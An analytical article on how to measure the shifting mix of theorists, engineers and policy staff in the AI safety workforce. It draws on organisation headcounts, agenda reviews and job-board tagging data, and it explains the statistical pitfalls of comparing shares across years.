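# Measuring the changing composition of the AI safety workforce over time

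## What is being measured, and why it is hard

The AI safety workforce consists of people whose paid work is to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, through technical research, governance or support for either. Its composition is the share of workers in each category, such as theorists or engineers. The field began with a few small research institutes in the 2000s. It now includes AI companies, specialist nonprofits, universities and government bodies, and many people who describe its history think the kind of person it employs has changed too.

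A common claim is that AI safety employers wanted mathematicians and philosophers in about 2014 and want machine-learning engineers in 2026, meaning people who can build, train and test models that learn from data. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a timeline of the field that runs to June 2026, similarly says that the centre of gravity "moved from philosophy to empirical work". It also notes that its percentages describe "the composition of the collection, not the composition of the world", since they depend on which events the author recorded. The same caution applies to most of the evidence on this subject. No census of AI safety workers exists, so anyone checking the claim has to use records that other people kept for other purposes.

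The claim is that mathematics and philosophy dominated skill demand in 2014 and that machine-learning engineering dominates it now. Either part could be wrong without the other. Skill demand means the abilities that employers seek, as distinct from those their staff or applicants already have.

### What one employer asked for in 2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, was among the first organisations to hire people for AI safety research. In 2014 Nate Soares, one of its researchers, wrote *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, a reading guide for people who hoped to join, and MIRI has kept it online with only light updates since 2015. The guide starts with set theory, computability and logic, and probability theory, then moves on to decision theory and "logical uncertainty", the problem of how to reason when one knows the rules of a system but cannot work out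 all their consequences. It includes first-order logic as preparation for studying how a system could reason reliably about another system more intelligent than itself. Type theory, category theory and topology are optional. Soares described the research as "much more like pure mathematics than software engineering or practical machine learning".

MIRI's formal research plan, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* by Soares and Fallenstein, matches the reading list. It has separate sections on world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter successors. MIRI announced the plan on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*.

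The guide is fair evidence of demand because Soares tied it to hiring. He wrote that researchers generally joined MIRI either by attending a workshop and getting to know the team or by making progress on the agenda alone and sending in the results. But it is evidence about a very small employer. A reader complained in the comments under *MIRI Research Guide*, the forum copy of the document, that it listed no AI textbook. Soares answered that knowledge of modern AI was useful but not a prerequisite for MIRI's active research. Other approaches would make more use of it, he said, but MIRI could not try them all because "there are currently only three of us".

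The choice of 2014 as a starting point also matters. MIRI announced that the guide replaced an older course list by Louie Helm. Helm's *Course Recommendations for Friendliness* advised readers to "Go study math and theoretical computer science", but it also listed functional programming, numerical analysis, parallel computing and machine learning. Soares dropped all four. When a reader asked whether MIRI had changed its mind, he replied that the lists differed mostly because Helm had included whatever seemed useful, while he included only what a reader directly needed to follow the current research. The current online guide again recommends a machine-learning course. A trend line for machine learning across these three lists would therefore dip and recover, and at least the dip would reflect a different rule for choosing textbooks more than any change in whom MIRI wanted to hire.

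### Degree, skill, agenda and demand

Much of the confusion over the claim comes from treating degrees, skills, research agendas and employer demand as the same thing. A degree certifies past training. *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2017) uses the economists Acemoglu and Autor's definition of a skill as a worker's capability for performing tasks, where a task is a unit of work that produces output. A research agenda is a line of work with shared aims or methods, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Demand is what employers want from the people they hire.

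A mathematician who has taught herself to train neural networks might take a job advertised as an engineering role on an interpretability team. She would correctly count as a mathematician in a table of degrees, as an engineer in a table of job advertisements, and under interpretability in a headcount by agenda.

In MIRI's early years, its research agenda was a poor guide to the skills it wanted to hire. In the discussion under Helm's list, a colleague of his explained that most of the institute's open problems were still philosophy problems. MIRI planned to turn them into mathematics and then solve them, so it was "not (at this stage) looking to hire great programmers". Anyone who inferred demand from the agenda would have concluded that MIRI was recruiting philosophers, when it wanted people with mathematical ability. This is one reason to be careful with the philosophical half of the 2014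 claim.

Claims about the later period need the same care. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that around the time of OpenAI's founding the field began a "partial paradigm shift" towards a more pragmatic and empirical approach. He is describing research agendas rather than the workforce. More experiments on trained models probably increase demand for engineers, but separate evidence is needed to show by how much, and whether employers want engineers in place of theorists or alongside them.

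Hiring is not a clean record of demand either, since an employer who wants three theorists and finds none will hire none. Labour economists partly address this by looking at pay. In *Implications of Skill-Biased Technological Change*, Berman, Bound and Machin (1997) treated non-production workers in manufacturing as the skilled group. In the United States between 1979 and 1987, that group's share of employment within industries rose by an average of 0.387 percentage points a year, while its pay rose from 1.53 to 1.57 times that of production workers. Employers were using more skilled labour even though it had become relatively more expensive, which a larger supply of skilled workers alone would not explain. Without pay data, a count of hires cannot distinguish growth in demand from growth in supply.

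### Who belongs in the count

Every share also depends on who is counted as part of the field. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post by two people who work on AI safety, claimed that almost nobody was working directly on the alignment of superintelligent AI, meaning work to make AI that is far more capable than people follow human values or instructions. It listed a few groups, most of them theoretical. A commenter that same year, who also counted work on current models, put the number doing "direct alignment work" at probably a few hundred. Theorists would make up much of the workforce under the narrow definition but only a small share under the wide one.

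Definitions can instead favor experimental work. The comments on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, a study based on interviews with employers, quote its definition of technical AI safety as research that takes "the current technological paradigm as its chief object of study". The definition includes theory, preferably with a strong foundation in experiment. One critic objected that it left out careful philosophy and pure mathematics, which is as technical as anything could be. Whether or not the critic is right, a survey using this definition will tend to record less demand for pure mathematicians, because it excludes some of the people who want them.

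### Stocks, flows and shares

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calls a measure a stock if it describes a single moment and a flow if it covers a period. For example, the number of people employed on 1 January is a stock, and the number hired during the year is a flow.

A field's share of the workforce (the stock) can differ greatly from its share of new hires (the flow). Suppose a workforce of 100 includes 20 theorists. Over a year, employers hire 50 more people, including 2 theorists, and nobody leaves. Theorists are then 4% of the flow but almost 15% of the stock (22 out of 150). The flow reflects a change in demand early, whereas the stock also reflects many earlier years of hiring. Comparing a stock from 2014 with a flow from 2026 would therefore exaggerate the change.

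Job vacancy figures are easy to misread because the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports a stock, an estimate of how many jobs are open on the last business day of the month. Jobs that take longer to fill therefore make up a larger share of openings than of postings. Suppose employers post 12 theory jobs and 12 engineering jobs over a year, and a theory job takes six months to fill while an engineering job takes two. On an average day, 6 theory jobs and 2 engineering jobs are open, so theory makes up 75% of openings but 50% of the year's postings.

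A category's share is its count divided by the total, so its share can fall while its count rises. If a field grows from 50 people to 500 and its theorists from 10 to 15, the number of theorists rises by half, but their share falls from 20% to 3% because the rest of the field grew faster. The same figures could be reported as growth in theory or as its near disappearance. A student deciding whether to train in theory needs to know both the count and the share, as well as how many people are competing for those places.

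A group's share of the workforce depends on whom researchers choose to count in the total. If 15 people in a field of 500 are theorists, their share is 3%. Including another 100 policy staff in the count lowers it to 2.5%, even though technical hiring has not changed.

Shares also fluctuate more when the total is small. When a team of three mathematicians hires one engineer, its share of mathematicians drops from 100% to 75%. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts AI research papers by topic, marks every year with fewer than 50 papers because "the shares are unstable". If 50 people were a random sample from a larger workforce, a measured share of 20% would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 9% to 31%. Much of the evidence from the field's early years rests on totals of that size or smaller.

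### Composition effects

Suppose the theorists' share really did fall from 20% to 3%. It could have fallen without a single employer changing its mind. Call an employer's weight *w* its fraction of the whole workforce, and call *s* the share of theorists among its own staff. The overall share *S* is the sum, over all employers, of weight times own share:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + … = Σ wᵢsᵢ

So *S* can change because the weights change or because the employers' own shares change. Economists call the part due to the weights a composition effect. In the invented figures below, a theory institute and an AI laboratory make up the field.

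| | Institute | Laboratory | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 theorists of 20 staff | 0 of 30 | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| End, if only the weights change | 15 of 30 | 0 of 470 | 15 of 500 (3%) |
| End, if only the institute's own share changes | 15 of 200 | 0 of 300 | 15 of 500 (3%) |
| End, if both change | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 | 15 of 500 (3%) |

The right-hand column is the same in all three endings. If only the weights change, the institute still wants the same proportion of theorists as before, but a laboratory that never wanted any has grown larger than it. If only the institute's own share changes, the institute itself has become a different kind of employer. The popular wording, in which employers "moved" from wanting one kind of person to wanting another, fits a change in the institute much better than it fits the growth of the laboratory.

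Berman, Bound and Machin split a change in the overall share into the two parts, using industries where the table has employers:

ΔS = Σ Δwᵢ · s̄ᵢ + Σ w̄ᵢ · Δsᵢ

Here Δ means the change between two dates, and a bar means the average of the values at those dates. In the bottom row, the institute's weight falls from 40% to 20%, and its own share of theorists falls from 50% to 15%. The change in weights accounts for 20 × 0.325 = 6.5 points of the 17-point fall, and the change inside the institute accounts for the other 35 × 0.30 = 10.5. Using averages is a convention. With the starting shares instead, the change in weights would account for 10 points, and with the final shares, only 3. The choice matters when a field has grown tenfold, and a careful estimate gives the range.

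Employers that did not exist in 2014 are also hard to account for. A company founded in 2021 had a weight of zero in 2014 and no share of theorists to compare with, so its arrival has to be counted either separately or as part of the change in weights.

Studies of other workforces suggest that composition effects may not explain everything. Berman, Bound and Griliches (1993), in *Changes in the Demand for Skilled Labor within U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, found that the shift towards skilled workers happened mostly within industries. Atalay and colleagues studied occupations using the text of newspaper job advertisements from 1960 to 2000, and found that changes in the tasks within occupations contributed at least as much to the decline of routine work as movement between occupations did. Similarly, a "research scientist" at one laboratory may have done quite different work in 2014 and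 2026, even though the title stayed the same.

MIRI is an example of change within a single employer. It reported in September 2016 that it also had an agenda focused on machine learning, and in March 2019 it invited people with a background in computer science or software engineering to apply as engineers, even if they didn't already know its research. Both statements appear in the dated notes at the top of Soares's guide and in its introduction. But the formula multiplies each employer's change by that employer's weight, so even a complete reversal at such a small institute would barely change the total for a field of several hundred people.

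### What the six kinds of source count

Nobody can observe skill demand directly across a whole field, so every source relies on a countable proxy. Of the six kinds available, only job advertisements and employer interviews record what employers want.

- Headcounts by research agenda count the people working on each line of research at a given date.
- Job advertisements count the openings that employers make public, with tags or requirements standing in for skills.
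- Employer interviews and surveys count the needs that managers and researchers describe when someone asks them.
- Training-programme admissions count the newcomers whom selectors accept in each round, by background or by field of study.
- Forum posts and papers count written work by topic, whoever wrote it and whether or not anyone paid for it.
- Grants count awards, or the money in them, by purpose, and so miss the safety staff whom AI companies pay out of their own revenue.

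## Counting researchers by research agenda

The most direct way to measure a workforce's composition is to list the employers, estimate each one's headcount, and sort them by what they work on. Stephen McAleese did this for AI safety in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. He counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. He estimated 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and governance in 2022, and about 600 and 500 in 2025. His latest count is from September 2025, more than a year ago.

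### From team pages to shares

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and then visited their websites. He estimated each organisation's full-time equivalent (FTE) staff from its team page, LinkedIn and published work, and calls the result "an intuitive guess". For AI companies such as Google DeepMind, he also used research agendas and papers, and he counted only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability. He gave each organisation a founding year, a closing year if it had one, a single research category and a single FTE figure. His total for any past year is the sum of the FTE figures for the organisations that existed then.

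The technical table gives a total of 645 FTEs, but its rows add up to 629, or 604 without three organisations that closed in 2024. McAleese uses these two lower totals in his text. The discrepancy goes back to Apart Research, which he had listed twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40. A reader noticed, and the table now has one row of 30. With both old rows the total would have been 649, so 645 was slightly wrong even then. Correcting this one organisation removed 20 FTEs, more than twice the table's 2025 figure for agent foundations.

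Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on agency, goals and decision-making, mostly done without experiments on trained models. It is the category closest to MIRI's work in 2014, so its share is the obvious one to take from the table. Adding up the rows for each year gives the following.

| Year | Agent foundations (FTEs) | All technical research (FTEs) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
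| 2014 | 10 | 56 | 18% |
| 2016 | 10 | 108 | 9% |
| 2020 | 12 | 154 | 8% |
| 2022 | 17 | 386 | 4% |
| 2023 | 18 | 522 | 3% |
| 2025 | 8 | 604 | 1% |

The fall is steep, but it starts from a low level for a field that mathematicians and philosophers supposedly dominated. The other 46 FTEs in 2014 are all in a miscellaneous category, which McAleese describes as mostly empirical. In 2025 that category is still the largest, with 190 FTEs. Interpretability has 122, evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave) have 100, and large language model safety has 82.

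The number of people in agent foundations grew until 2023. It then dropped because McAleese records MIRI's technical work as ending in 2024 and lists MIRI again in his non-technical table, as an advocacy organisation with 5 FTEs. If MIRI's ten researchers had stayed, agent foundations' share in 2025 would have been 18 out of 614, or 3%. Most of the fall from 18% comes from growth in other agendas, and the rest from MIRI's exit.

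### Present sizes in past years

McAleese has only one FTE figure per organisation, and he confirmed in the comments that he applied it to every year since the organisation's founding. His count therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it began, and the same 30 make up more than half of his 2014 total. One reader remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, while McAleese had estimated about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and gave the DeepMind row as an example.

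His 2022 post used a different rule, which assumes that an organisation starts with one person and grows steadily to its current size. Applying that rule to the 2025 table gives about 22 FTEs in 2014 and 25 in 2015, which fits the reader's memory much better. It also raises the share of agent foundations in 2014 from 18% to 28%. Other reasonable changes move the figure further.

| Assumption about 2014 | Theorists (FTEs) | Total (FTEs) | Share |
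|---|---|---|---|
| Present sizes throughout, as in the table | 10 | 56 | 18% |
| Every organisation grows steadily from one person | 6 | 22 | 28% |
| MIRI has three researchers | 3 | 49 | 6% |
| DeepMind has no safety researchers yet | 10 | 26 | 38% |
| The Future of Humanity Institute also counts as theory | 20 | 56 | 36% |
| No DeepMind researchers, and the institute counts as theory | 20 | 26 | 77% |

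The figure of three researchers at MIRI at the time is Soares's own. The Future of Humanity Institute was an Oxford research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and McAleese classifies it as miscellaneous technical research. No row here is a good estimate of the true share, but together they show that we can't tell from the table whether theorists were a small minority or a large majority in 2014, because the field was so small that the answer depends on how a single employer is counted.

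The rule about past sizes also affects an argument over how many people McAleese has missed. A reader pointed out that his estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 in the 2022 post to over 100 in the 2025 one. The reader suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and that the true current total might be 50% to 100% higher than his. McAleese answered that he had added organisations and switched to the simpler rule, which applies each organisation's present size to past years. The switch probably accounts for most of the increase, since the same list of organisations gives 108 FTEs for 2016 with present sizes and about 34 with steady growth. The revisions are therefore poor evidence of an undercount, although there is better evidence for one.

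### One label per organisation

McAleese keeps each organisation's category constant over time, as well as its size. OpenAI counts as language-model safety from 2016, two years before it released its first GPT model. MIRI stays in agent foundations from 2000 to 2024, even though it later adopted a machine-learning agenda and tried to recruit engineers.

McAleese's table cannot show whether employers changed what they wanted. In Berman, Bound and Machin's formula, the part of a change that happens within employers is Σ w̄ᵢ · Δsᵢ, where sᵢ is here an employer's share of theorists. In the table that share is either 0 or 1 and never changes, so every Δsᵢ is zero and so is the sum. The whole fall from 18% to 1% would therefore be attributed to organisations opening, closing and differing in size, even if every employer in the table had replaced its theorists with engineers.

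Giving each organization a single label also misclassifies people in the present. McAleese counts all 40 of his FTEs at Anthropic as interpretability researchers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of who is working on what, lists interpretability as one of thirteen safety teams at the company. Removing Anthropic from the category would shrink it by a third, from 122 FTEs to 82, but the true correction is smaller because Anthropic has a large interpretability team.

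By contrast, McAleese probably undercounts theory researchers. He enters all 50 FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, under evaluations. But the institute also funds and works on what Arb Research calls asymptotic guarantees, the use of complexity theory, game theory and learning theory to prove that a safety method would work given enough data and computing power. Arb Research estimates that 5 to 10 FTEs work on this, about as many as McAleese counts in all of agent foundations.

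Adding those people, the Alignment Research Center (a theoretical research group with 4 FTEs) and one FTE under "provably safe AI" to agent foundations brings theory to between 18 and 23 FTEs, or 3% to 4% of the technical total. A very generous count that also includes every group McAleese labels multi-agent, interdisciplinary, value learning or brain-like AI gives between 43 and 48 FTEs, or 7% to 8%. Theory is therefore a small part of technical safety research in 2025 on either count, and the table supports this conclusion much more firmly than any conclusion about 2014.

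### People outside the list

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic group in the table, objected that McAleese was counting only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. He wrote that many academics do safety research without using that label and that the technical list left out many Chinese groups, including some that do use it. He added that CHAI had about 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese listed 10.

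McAleese accepted the first point. He said his count would miss a researcher who divides her time between alignment methods and ordinary model testing, and that he might add an "other" category for such people. His technical list has one Chinese university group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. A different reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table. Arb Research names 29 people at DeepMind under the heading "some names", which also suggests that 30 is too low. McAleese conceded that he could be underestimating both DeepMind and Anthropic, and that many of their other staff might work on safety some of the time.

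Most of these missing people probably work with trained models, so including them would lower the share of theory further. Independent researchers are a likely exception. McAleese's 2022 count included about 80 people who did not belong to a listed organisation, more than a quarter of the technical total. He found them by checking everyone who had posted in the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. The 2025 table has rows for a few individuals but no equivalent group. People who post there without a company job probably lean more towards theory than company staff do, so leaving them out makes theory's 2025 share look lower. Their omission also means that the doubling from 300 to 600 is based on two different kinds of list. Estimating how many people every list misses is a separate problem that requires several lists.

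The non-technical count has changed even more. In 2022, after readers objected, McAleese cut his figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, to about 4, but in 2025 he gave it 25. Someone who works there told him that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. So some of the apparent fivefold growth in non-technical work reflects a looser definition.

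That growth still matters to the claim that machine-learning engineers now dominate, because the claim could hold for technical research and easily be false for AI safety as a whole. With 500 non-technical and 604 technical FTEs, engineers could make up half of the workforce only if 552 of the technical staff, about nine in ten, were engineers. If there were actually 250 non-technical FTEs, about seven in ten would be enough.

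### Counting agendas instead of organisations

Arb Research estimates full-time equivalents (FTEs) for each research agenda, wherever the people work, instead of using a single label. Its 2025 review covers the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, relied on public information, and gave most estimates as ranges. They left out policy, misuse and general tests of AI capabilities. They also collected papers for each agenda, and those counts belong with the evidence from publications.

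| Type of work | McAleese (FTEs) | Arb Research (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 13, of which agent foundations 8 | 14–73, leaving aside agent foundations |
| Interpretability | 122 | 384–934 |
| Control (getting safe work out of models that may be working against their users) | 11 | 5–50 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 20–70 |
| Iterative alignment | no such category | more than 500 |

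The figures for theory and interpretability in the right-hand column are sums of several entries, not headcounts. Arb Research allows one person to appear under several agendas, and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, appears under five. The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same ten names and the same range, 30 to 60 FTEs, so adding them may count one group twice. Even at the low end, the entries outside iterative alignment add up to more than 1,100, nearly twice McAleese's total. Overlap explains some of that gap, and McAleese's undercounting of companies and universities probably explains some of the rest.

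The sources agree better on agendas small enough for one or two people to know everyone in them. Arb Research gives 3 FTEs to the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and McAleese gives 2 to Kosoy's organisation, CORAL. The previous year's edition of the review put 1 to 10 FTEs on the agenda of Dovetail Research, which its founder, Alex Altair, corrected to an average of 2 over 2024. Dovetail makes up most of McAleese's agent foundations total for 2025, with 5 FTEs. These differences are proportionally large but involve only a handful of people. Nobody who has looked closely has found a large group of agent foundations researchers in the listed organisations.

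### Whether to count another 500 people

Iterative alignment is Arb Research's name for improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting it in response to its output. At most AI companies, this is the job of the post-training teams, who turn a raw language model into a usable product. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs do it "in some sense". This training is a main reason that current models follow instructions and refuse some dangerous requests, and supporters of the approach expect it to keep working as models improve. But a company would need most of the same staff even if it saw no large-scale risk, because customers want models that do as they ask. So some of the 500 belong in a count of people paid to reduce large-scale risks, but many probably do not.

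Including everyone who trains language-model assistants at companies would cut the 2025 share of agent foundations from 1.3% to 0.7%, and that of the wider group of 18 to 23 theorists from between 3% and 4% to about 2%. The 2014 shares would not change, because no company was training such assistants then. The decline since 2014 would therefore be steeper, even though the number of theorists would be the same.

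The effect on engineering is much larger. If the 500 are all machine-learning engineers, they alone would be 45% of the technical total. Engineers would then make up half of the whole workforce if half of McAleese's technical staff were engineers. Without the 500, nine in ten would have to be. Interpretability's share would drop from 20% to 11%. Theory's share in 2025 is small either way, but whether engineers now dominate depends mostly on who is counted as working in AI safety.

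### Dated positions

Knowing when each person started and left a job would solve the problem of present sizes. AI Watch, a public database that Issa Rice began building in October 2017, is an attempt to record these dates. Each row lists a person, an organisation, a job title and, where contributors could find them, start and end dates. The AI Watch code repository includes instructions for contributors to check LinkedIn, blog posts and old copies of team pages archived in the Wayback Machine.

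The workforce on a given date is everyone who had started by then and had not yet left. Because this count is based on actual jobs, it could replace the guess that DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2010. The data also include job titles, and a title such as "research engineer" describes a person's skills more closely than an agenda such as "interpretability" does.

In practice, the database has serious gaps. Rice writes that he has not added many of the start and end dates because they are hard to find, and that some former staff of the main organisations are missing. The missing staff make counts for past years too low, while the missing end dates make counts for later years too high because people who have left are still included. For example, if an institute always has ten researchers and replaces two each year, a database without end dates will show 20 after five years. This would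 exaggerate the later size of older employers such as MIRI, and therefore the share of researchers working on theory in later years.

AI Watch's rules for inclusion also differ from McAleese's. It includes people who have published something new about AI safety and office managers at safety organisations. When Rice cannot tell which employees of a company building advanced AI work on safety, he adds all of them. Anyone counting by job title would first have to remove the support staff and the employees who don't work on safety.

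AI Watch has also lagged behind the field. A reader of McAleese's 2022 count reported that AI Watch lacked several well-known researchers, along with the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research and Conjecture, a London safety company. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had used the database to estimate that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. Contributors record the date of the last major update for each organisation, so users can check how current its entries are. McAleese's table is the better source for 2025, but AI Watch is more useful for the early years, because there were few employers then and their archived team pages can show how many people worked at each.

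### From agenda to skill

A headcount by agenda still has to be converted into skills. Call q_a the share of the workforce on agenda *a*, and call r_a the fraction of people on that agenda who have a particular skill. The share of the whole workforce with that skill is

p = Σ q_a · r_a

McAleese estimates q_a, and Arb Research gives rough figures from which a reader could estimate it. Neither measures r_a. Treating the agent foundations share as the share of mathematicians requires assuming that everyone in agent foundations is a mathematician and that nobody elsewhere is.

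Interpretability is the clearest case where this fails. Much of it consists of training tools on the internal activity of large models and running experiments with them, which takes engineering. But Arb Research's review also places Timaeus and Simplex under interpretability. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory based on algebraic geometry, to study how structure forms in networks during training. Simplex studies the geometry of models' internal representations. McAleese also labels both groups interpretability, and counts 8 FTEs at Timaeus and 2 at Simplex, together more than in all of agent foundations.

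The names in an agenda's entry show who contributes to it, but not whether an employer is paying for their skills. The web edition's entry, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), lists the philosopher David Chalmers alongside machine-learning researchers such as Nanda and Been Kim. The reviewers also label the general approach of many agendas, but these labels do not separate mathematicians from engineers. They class pragmatic interpretability as cognitive research, and they give much the same label to work on "tiling agents", which descends from MIRI's early programme and concerns how a system could modify itself without losing its goals.

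Some agendas deliberately combine theory and engineering. AE Studio, which Arb Research estimates has 15 FTEs, looks for overlooked ideas by working with theorists who could use engineering help, and then builds prototypes. A count by agenda puts all 15 FTEs under one heading.

The missing fractions could change the result a good deal. If a fifth of McAleese's 122 interpretability FTEs were doing mainly mathematical work, that would be 24 people, three times as many as in agent foundations. If half were, the two agendas would have 69 mathematicians between them, or 11% of technical staff and about seven times MIRI's ten in the 2014 row. Both fractions are invented, and half is probably too high. But the headcounts are compatible with either, so they cannot show that the field employs fewer mathematicians than it did, even though agent foundations has shrunk to a very small share of them.

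## What job advertisements ask for

Job advertisements list the skills employers want directly, unlike headcounts by research agenda. The fullest analysis of AI safety advertisements so far uses the job board of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The organisation's staff choose which vacancies to list and label each one with skills, so the figures reflect both what employers want and what the staff look for.

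### From vacancy to tag

According to the FAQ for the 80,000 Hours job board, staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and also take suggestions from experts, colleagues and the public. They normally spend less than a minute deciding whether to list a job if they already know the organisation and the type of role, and longer if they don't. Each AI safety job they accept gets one or more skill tags, such as "research" or "policy".

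A job can qualify if it might help someone work on a major problem now or give them skills and contacts for doing so later. Barnes, who manages the board, gives the example of a job at a cybersecurity organisation that provides experience in AI security. The board can therefore list jobs for their training value alongside jobs that reduce risks directly. Barnes also warns that "what we post is shaped by our own values". According to the FAQ, the board probably under-represents new organisations, jobs outside the United States and Britain, and large employers with too many vacancies for the staff to review. The last group could well include the big AI companies.

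### Three years of postings

Barnes gave the board's data to Żurek, who counted the tags on AI safety and security postings for *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026). The postings came from 540 organisations and ran from 13 March 2023 to 9 March 2026. Her category of AI labs consists of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The last column below is her totals minus the labs.

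| Skill tag | All postings (3,654) | AI labs (645) | All other employers (3,009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 37.1% | 44.3% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 14.0% | 26.6% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% | 16.8% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% | 12.3% |

Postings have 1.6 tags on average, and the table leaves out the less common tags, so the percentages in a column may not add up to 100%. At AI labs, the information security tag is more common than the research tag, and about two-thirds of postings have the security tag, the software tag or both. The popular account of the field includes mathematicians and machine-learning engineers but not security specialists. But as with the staff who train commercial language models, only some of the security jobs belong in a count of the AI safety workforce, because an AI company would need to protect its systems and trade secrets anyway.

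The tags cannot show whether machine-learning engineers dominate, because there is no tag for machine learning. A job proving theorems and a job running experiments on language models could both be tagged only "research". In a follow-up, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Żurek notes that posts about hiring often leave "research" undefined. The word usually seems to mean technical research, but it can include legal or policy research.

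The overlaps between tags set rough limits on how many postings are for machine-learning engineers or mathematicians. The research tag, the software engineering tag or both appear on 1,967 postings, or 54% of the total. Nearly all machine-learning jobs should be in that group, but it also includes 414 postings tagged for both research and policy. Without those, the figure is about 43%, which still includes any jobs for mathematicians and ordinary software developers. Machine-learning engineering therefore probably accounts for less than half of all postings, though it could easily be a majority of the technical ones. The limits on mathematics are much looser. The research tag appears without the software engineering tag on 1,209 postings, or 33%, and the tags don't show whether ten or several hundred of those were for mathematicians.

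Żurek's percentages also cannot show a trend, because each one pools three years. The years are not equally represented either. She reports that the 298 postings with the "strategy" tag after 1 June 2024 were 12.2% of all postings from that period. This implies a total of about 2,440, so two-thirds of her data come from the last 21 months. The board's staff could calculate shares for each year from the posting dates, but the series would still begin in 2023, nine years after the claimed starting point.

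### When the board changes

80,000 Hours introduced the strategy tag in mid-2024. Before then, it tagged strategy jobs as "operations", so a chart of the operations tag could show a fall at that point even if employers wanted the same people as before. Żurek used the AI model Claude to estimate how many of the 702 postings tagged "operations" really belonged there. Her estimate was about 554, but she calls it unreliable because it assumes that the later ratio of strategy to operations jobs also held earlier.

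In March 2025, the board's staff published *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (80,000 Hours, 2025), which reports an average of 63 AI-related postings a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024. Research was the most common skill throughout. Demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023 and stayed high in 2024, "coinciding with our updated career path rankings", which had moved AI governance and policy to the top. The staff may have searched harder for policy jobs after ranking policy careers highest. Employers may also have wanted more policy staff, since government postings briefly outnumbered nonprofit ones in early 2024. The report offers no way to separate the two explanations, and the staff add that they have become better at finding jobs over the years.

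Another part of the board provides clearer evidence that searching harder can change the numbers. In October 2022, at the request of a group called High Impact Engineers, 80,000 Hours split its "engineering" tag, which had covered both software and physical engineering, such as mechanical or biomedical work. In *An Analysis of Engineering Jobs on the 80,000 Hours Job Board*, Jessica of High Impact Engineers counted the physical engineering jobs in her saved email alerts. They rose from fewer than five a month to about ten from July 2023, while the total number of new jobs on the board stayed fairly steady. The staff told her they had made a push in June and July to find technical jobs in biosecurity, and all the engineering alerts from those two months were for such jobs. Her emails may be incomplete, but she reasonably thought it very unlikely that the employers had suddenly started hiring,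 because many of them had existed for years.

The old engineering label is also a poor guide to demand for software engineers. *80k's job board has an amazing Airtable view*, a forum post by people who built a version of the board for developers, reported that filtering for "engineering" returned 170 jobs, 75% of them unrelated to software.

The board has kept changing. 80,000 Hours committed its new effort to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). In July 2026 it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, as it explains in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026). Żurek's data end before the second change. Anyone who extends her series should follow a fixed list of employers and collect all of their advertisements,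 so that a change in the board staff's priorities does not look like a change in employers' demand.

### What one new institute does to the figures

Even a perfectly consistent job board would show shifts in what advertisements ask for when new employers start posting, without any existing employer changing its requirements. UK AISI is a large example in Żurek's figures for public institutions, where it accounts for 215 of the 386 postings. She also reports the institute's figures separately, so readers can subtract them to get figures for the other public bodies.

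| Skill tag | UK AISI (215) | Other public bodies (171) | All public bodies (386) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 71 (33.0%) | 20 (11.7%) | 91 (23.6%) |
| Research | 117 (54.4%) | 69 (40.4%) | 186 (48.2%) |
| Policy | 84 (39.1%) | 128 (74.9%) | 212 (54.9%) |

The overall share for software engineering is the average of the two groups, weighted by their numbers of postings:

0.557 × 33.0% + 0.443 × 11.7% = 23.6%

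Without UK AISI, the share would be 11.7%. If the other bodies had always advertised in the same proportions, the institute's arrival would have doubled the public sector's share of software engineering and cut its share of policy from 75% to 55%. This composition effect matters to anyone choosing a career, because the new engineering jobs are real, but it does not mean that any government department switched from seeking policy experts to seeking programmers.

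The size of the effect depends on how well postings correspond to jobs. Żurek acknowledges that some employers advertise one job several times while others use one posting to fill several jobs, but she doubts that this changes her results much. She is probably right about the full dataset. If half of UK AISI's postings were repeats, software engineering's share of all 3,654 postings would drop only from 20.7% to 20.4%, but its share of public-sector postings would drop from 23.6% to 19.9%.

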